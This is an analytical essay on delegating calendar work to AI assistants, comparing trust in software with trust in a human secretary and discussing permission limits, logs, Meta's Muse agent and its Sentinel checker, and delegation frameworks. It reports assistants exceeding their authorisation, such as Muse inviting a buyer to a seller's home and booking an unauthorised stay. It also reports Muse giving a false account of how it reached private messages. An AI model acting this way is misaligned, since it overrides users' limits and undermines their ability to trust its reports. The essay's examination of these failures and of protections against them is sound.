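The same research found that Claude took an average of 12 actions per instruction from experts in the subject and five from novices. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often, judging by signs such as passing tests and saved code, though Anthropic couldn't follow what happened to the work afterwards. Helen is an expert on her own week, so she may be well placed to direct an assistant and recognise its mistakes if she checks its work.

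### How Martin would earn the same trust

Few employers wait for 360 flawless decisions before they trust a secretary. When Helen hired Martin, she could ask his previous employer about him, watch him for a few weeks, and assume that he knew how to behave and wanted to keep his job. An AI assistant offers an employer only some of these reasons for trust.

References have the closest equivalent in software, and software can draw on more users' experience. Martin's previous employer can describe only his work for one office, while thousands of people may use the same version of an assistant. Showing that a serious mistake happens less than once in a thousand decisions takes about 3,000 decisions without one. At ten each working day, Helen would need more than a year to collect that many, but a thousand users could do it in a morning. Their records wouldn't show how well the assistant knew Helen,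 and users would have to find and report the serious mistakes. The larger difficulty is that the maker holds most of the records, so its account of them is like a reference written by the applicant.

Kozierok and Maes's method is a form of probation, but a few weeks of good work are stronger evidence about Martin than about software. People who are careful with forty appointments are usually careful with the forty-first, even if it is of a new kind. AI assistants are less consistent across tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that models mostly coped well with faulty tools, yet many did worse when the instructions were reworded, a change that would rarely affect a secretary's work. Martin will also be the same person after his probation ends, whereas an update may replace the model behind Helen's assistant overnight without changing the assistant's name.

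Martin and Helen also share unspoken norms. He wouldn't telephone a courier every minute or read a client's medical appointment aloud to a caller. Language models learn many such norms from the text they train on, and usually follow them. But the assistant called Faff did telephone a courier every minute, so Helen has less reason to assume that an assistant will follow a rule she never thought to state than that Martin will.

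The clearest difference between Martin and a software assistant is that the software has nothing to lose. Martin wants to keep his job, so he is careful whether or not Helen is looking. Hardin would count that wish as grounds for trusting him, and it supports Helen's trust where a record of observed work is weakest. Only the maker of a software assistant has anything comparable at stake, and one missed appointment among millions of users hardly threatens its business. In *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Rogers quotes a 1995 interview in which Maes predicted that people would question who is responsible when an agent buys something its user doesn't want, though she was convinced that we wouldn't be able to live without agents. A maker that had to pay for the damage would have a stronger reason to prevent it. Until makers do, Helen has reason to keep sampling her assistant's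 work long after she would have stopped checking Martin's.

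## How limits on authority reduce the trust required

Sampling shows Helen how often her assistant goes wrong, but she can also limit how much damage a mistake can do. Employers usually have more options than the two the argument offers, which are to check everything or to leave the assistant alone because good evidence supports trusting it. They can let a new secretary book rooms from the first day but not sign contracts, so nobody needs to watch the bookings or know yet how the secretary would handle a contract. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the possible damage from an AI agent's failure likewise grows with the permissions its user has granted.

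Limits are most useful against the rare disasters that a good record can't rule out. Losing one client in every thousand invitations would cancel out everything the assistant saves Helen. Suppose she answers clients herself, and the worst remaining mistake wastes an hour. That mistake would waste an average of 0.06 minutes per invitation if it happened once in a thousand invitations, and only 0.6 if it happened once in a hundred. Helen therefore no longer needs a record of 3,000 decisions to rule out such a mistake. If two of her ten daily invitations come from clients, she gives up at most seven of the 35 minutes a day that a flawless assistant would save her.

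### What the assistant can reach

An assistant with read-only access can see the calendar but not change it, so neither a bad guess nor a malicious invitation can lead it to delete events or create double bookings. It can still reveal what it reads, as Shane Mac found when his agent posted his bank balances. Helen could limit the assistant to seeing only which times are busy, but then it couldn't tell a client meeting from a haircut. Either way, she has to make every change herself.

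A separate account lets the assistant do more without changing anything in Helen's own account. ChatPRD's *How to Safely Delegate Calendar Scheduling to an AI Agent* sets out a workflow based on Claire Vo's use of OpenClaw. The agent has its own email address and calendar, and can read the user's calendar but not edit it. The user asks the agent to list the exact permissions it needs, and cancels the authorisation if the consent screen shows any others. The user then forwards a single confirmation email. The agent creates the event in its own calendar and sends an invitation, which the user checks against the email before accepting. If the date is wrong, the agent deletes its own event and sends a new invitation, without changing the rest of the user's calendar.

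The separate identity also lets other people see who is writing to them, and lets Helen tell the assistant's entries from her own. Otherwise, she might act on the assistant's entries as automatically as Nguyen buys whatever is on his shared shopping list.

The workflow takes a lot of effort for what it achieves, because it handles only events that somebody has already arranged and the user checks every one. If Helen takes two minutes to enter an appointment by hand, but 30 seconds to forward the email and a minute to check and accept the invitation, she saves 30 seconds. She could save more by leaving invitations unanswered until she next looks over her week. Until then, a wrong one would be a tentative entry in her calendar that nobody else knew about.

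### What the assistant may do

Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, has separate permissions for different types of action. Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, according to Meta. They must approve every purchase. For other tasks, they decide whether Muse may act without asking and how long that permission lasts, and they can withdraw it at any time. A separate system, Sentinel, checks each action Muse proposes and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains.

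According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta's engineers assumed that Muse would make mistakes and that attackers would sometimes reach it through the data it reads. They therefore built it so that it can't override Sentinel or see real passwords. Muse also ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected inbox, which attackers could otherwise use to take over the user's other accounts.

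To avoid approval fatigue, Muse goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised, according to Axios. But permission for a type of action also covers cases the user didn't foresee. In late September, Matt Robb was selling a CA$15 keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, and a standing setting for messages let Muse arrange for a buyer to collect it from his building, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb had expected Muse to ask for approval again before anyone visited.

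Robb was out when the buyer arrived at about 9:15 in the evening. At 9:27 an automatic reply told the buyer, "Yep I'm here!" NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reports from Robb's screenshots that the buyer gave up at 9:38 and left him a negative rating. Permission to reply to messages had covered both confirming that the keyboard was still for sale and inviting a stranger to his home. Permission to answer invitations would be just as broad for Helen, since it would cover both accepting a webinar and turning down her most important client. She could divide the permission by sender or by type of reply, but she would have to choose and remember each additional setting.

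Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and it said it would. An instruction like this is weaker than a limit enforced by separate software because the model may not follow it, just as Gemini 3.1 Pro often broke the rule against quoting costs in *CalBench*. But some limits are hard for software to enforce. A program can easily recognise a payment, but recognising that a friendly message promises a visit takes some of the same judgement that the assistant failed to show.

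A spending cap needs no such judgement. If an assistant can spend at most £50 a month, the user can't lose more than that, however foolish the purchases, but the assistant has to ask about anything more expensive. The cap must apply to total spending, since a limit on each purchase would allow any number of small ones. It must also cover every way of paying, including the store credit that Annica Benning's assistant used. Muse pays through a service called Link, which hides the real card number and generates one that works only once. This limits what a dishonest shop can do with the card details, but it doesn't limit the price of the purchase the user approved.

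A spending cap would not have helped Robb, who stood to lose only CA$15, and would seldom help with a calendar. Helen needs limits on actions instead, such as one change per meeting or two messages per person per day. Under the first limit, the Electric Elves assistant that postponed a meeting almost 50 times would have stopped after one postponement. A limit can even protect a commitment the assistant doesn't know about. If the assistant may book only mornings without asking, it can't book over Helen's school run without her approval, even though the school run isn't recorded anywhere. In exchange, Helen has to reply to the client who wants 2:30 instead of leaving it to the assistant.

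### Delays, logs and compensation

Software can hold an assistant's reply for an hour before sending it. During that hour Helen can cancel the reply and nobody else will know it existed, so the action is reversible. But the delay protects her only if she reads the reply in time, and if she reads every reply, she is back to checking everything. The recipient also waits an hour for an answer.

A log of the assistant's actions helps Helen notice mistakes sooner, though it doesn't prevent them, and gives her the records from which to draw her random sample. Muse keeps a log of what it has done and plans to do, and of every permission the user has approved. The software that carries out the actions should produce the log, because a model's own account may be false. When the journalist Jason Aten asked Muse how it had obtained his private messages, it answered that it was syncing notifications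 from his device. Meta says this explanation was wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*. The company also denies that Muse could have read the messages without his permission, and what happened on his computer remains unclear.

Compensation doesn't undo a mistake, but it moves some of the loss to someone else. Meta says Link's protections cover damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases, at no charge to Muse's users. Money can make up for most bad purchases. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* mentions a non-refundable Airbnb stay that, according to one Meta employee, Muse booked without authorisation, and money could make up for that too. Compensation is a poor remedy for a missed appointment, because the person who waited is usually not the person the policy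 covers.

### What undoing cannot restore

If the assistant cancels a meeting by mistake, Helen can restore it, but she can't give the other people back their time or undo the damage to their opinion of her. Muse apologized to Robb's buyer and offered to reschedule the sale, but the buyer had still wasted his evening.

Any calendar action that notifies other people is therefore at least partly irreversible. Some of these actions can still be allowed, since Martin occasionally annoys people too, and most will soon forget a stray notice about an internal meeting. Ten stray notices to the same client would be more serious, so a cap on how often the assistant may contact any one person helps limit harm that an undo button can't reverse.

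Helen could first stop checking the actions that nobody else sees. The table gives one possible order for lifting checks. It assumes that the assistant works from its own account, that Helen keeps a log, and that the assistant gets each new permission only after a good record on that kind of decision.

| Calendar action | Limits under which it could go unchecked | What Helen gives up |
|---|---|---|
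| Adding reminders and tentative entries | A separate calendar that only she can see | One calendar for everything |
| Accepting internal meetings that don't clash | Approved hours only, at least a week ahead, replies held for an hour | Quick answers, and help with urgent invitations |
| Offering times to colleagues | Times from a list she has approved, one offer per person | Better times that aren't on the list |
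| Moving internal meetings she called | One move per meeting, three attendees at most | Help with the meetings that are hardest to rearrange |
| Declining invitations or negotiating with clients | None of these limits is enough, so it should ask | Most of the saving on these tasks |

The first row requires almost no trust in the assistant's competence. If it made ten wrong tentative entries in a day, Helen could undo the mistakes by deleting them in two or three minutes, provided she hadn't already acted on one. Each later row requires more evidence. Step 4 still holds, but the evidence now has to support two narrower claims, that the assistant will stay within its limits and that it will perform acceptably within them.

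### Google DeepMind's framework

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) set out a general scheme for matching authority to tasks. They describe a task by characteristics including criticality (how bad a failure would be), reversibility and verifiability (how easily somebody can check the result). They class sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible.

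An agent can have standing permission for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. For critical tasks, it gets permission only when needed and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that has earned little trust works under value caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, software automatically withdraws its permissions. An agent that passes part of a task to another agent may hand over only the permissions that part requires.

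Tomašev and colleagues would delegate a task to an agent only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely, and would otherwise keep dividing the task until its parts meet that test. Finding an hour when eight people are free meets the test, because a program can compare their calendars. But a decision about whether Helen should see the client before the colleague can be checked only by asking her, and dividing it into smaller parts would raise the same question. The researchers accept that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify what matters and give repeated feedback. Their scheme would therefore let an agent search for meeting times well before letting it decide whose meeting takes priority.

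The paper proposes the scheme but doesn't report a trial of it with users or working assistants. One open question is who would rate the stakes. A half-hour meeting with a colleague looks routine, but the stakes are higher if the colleague is about to resign. If the assistant does the rating, it can misjudge the stakes as easily as it misjudges the meeting, and if Helen rates every invitation, she uses the attention she hoped to save. A crude rule, such as asking her about anyone outside the company, avoids both problems but produces needless prompts and still misses the meeting with the colleague.

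Nobody knows, either, how well a reputation would predict an agent's behaviour on a new kind of task. The researchers warn that an agent could build up a good record by accepting only easy work. Much of what they propose, such as deposits that an agent forfeits if it fails, is for markets in which agents hire one another. They concede that for small, predictable tasks the overhead could exceed the value of the task. Most of Helen's invitations are like this, so she could match the agent's authority to the stakes but would have little use for the rest of what they propose.

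### The case against giving up control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people cede to an AI agent, the greater the risk to people. They distinguish five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it chooses which tools to use and how; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

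Mitchell and colleagues examine the values at stake at each level of autonomy. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks and needs less guidance. But errors at one step carry over to the next, actions that are safe separately can do harm together, and an agent with access to more accounts can expose more private information. People are also more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is usually right. The paper recalls a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and only people comparing different warning systems discovered the error. It finds no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

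Their conclusion doesn't cover an assistant that may only accept meetings and suggest times, because they define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They consider systems under some human control a better balance of risk and benefit. Their premise does apply to Helen, because every permission she adds brings some risk, but the total can still be small. A wrong entry in a private calendar wastes a few seconds, whereas nobody could have limited the harm from a mistaken nuclear launch.

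The products that people use for calendar work are harder to classify. According to Sheasha, Muse builds its own tools and can write its own connections to other services. Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels classes any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, so Muse would count as fully autonomous even when a user only asks it to book a dentist's appointment. Under the definition in their text, the classification depends on whether Sentinel and the sealed-off computer on which Muse runs actually constrain it.

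At lower levels of autonomy, developers control what the agent can run and can, for example, block messages to third parties, but an agent that writes code may open a breach that its developers didn't foresee. This is a reason to put the limit outside the agent. If the calendar service refuses all changes from the assistant's account, the assistant can't get around the refusal by writing code unless the service has a flaw. The risk also depends on what the agent can access. A simple program with full access to Helen's email could do more damage than a code-writing agent that sees only one forwarded message.

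Limits on authority do not address another drawback of giving up control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) cites research suggesting that people's sense of agency decreases as AI systems become more autonomous. Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that delegation is legitimate only if users keep the practical ability to supervise and judge. If the assistant handles every routine invitation correctly for a year, Helen may know less about her working week and be slower to notice a wrong entry.

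### Who enforces the limits

With limits, Helen doesn't have to trust the assistant as much, but she has to trust whoever built the limits and enforces them, so limits may seem only to move the problem. With Muse, she is largely trusting Meta, which makes the assistant, the Sentinel that restrains it and the log that records what both have done.

A Reuters investigation in November gave some support to this worry. A Meta employee reported that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she said she had never let it use. According to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, a colleague had found that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default. IBTimes UK reports that in Reuters' tests, Muse read Signal messages through Android notifications, and on a Mac it used accessibility and screenshot tools that the user had allowed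 during set-up. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant, and Google said Android users must deliberately grant access to notifications. Even if both are right, people can click "allow" during set-up without realising that this gives access to their private messages. Mateescu counts authority gained through default settings or broad consent as a failure of authorisation.

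Still, trusting a limit is easier to justify than trusting an assistant's judgement. Outsiders don't need to know anything about Helen's preferences to test whether software blocks a forbidden action. After Aten's complaint, the developer Manton Reece wrote a program that tried to read the database of Apple's Messages app on his own Mac. The operating system blocked it because he hadn't granted the program full access to the disk. When he tried to reach the database through another program that had such access, the system prompted him to confirm. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, concludes that Meta couldn't override this protection. His test covered only the database, and the screenshots in Reuters' later tests show that closing one route to a message may leave another open. But such gaps are easier to repair than poor judgement. On 16 November, Apple released a test version of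 macOS that separates accessibility access from broader control of the device, though permissions that users had already granted stay in effect.

The enforcer can also be a different company from the assistant's maker, as Apple is from Meta. Suppose an assistant attempts a forbidden change once in a thousand invitations, and the calendar service wrongly lets through one such attempt in a thousand. If the two failures are independent, a forbidden change gets through once in a million invitations. The failures are less likely to be independent when one company makes both products. If a user connects Google's assistant to Google Calendar on an Android phone, one bad decision at Google could weaken the assistant, the calendar and the phone's permissions.

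Limiting what an assistant may change doesn't limit what its maker does with the data it reads. At the launch of Muse, Meta said that later in 2026 it would introduce a version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds, so that Meta could not open it. Without that encryption, anyone who connects a calendar to Muse has to trust Meta not to read it.
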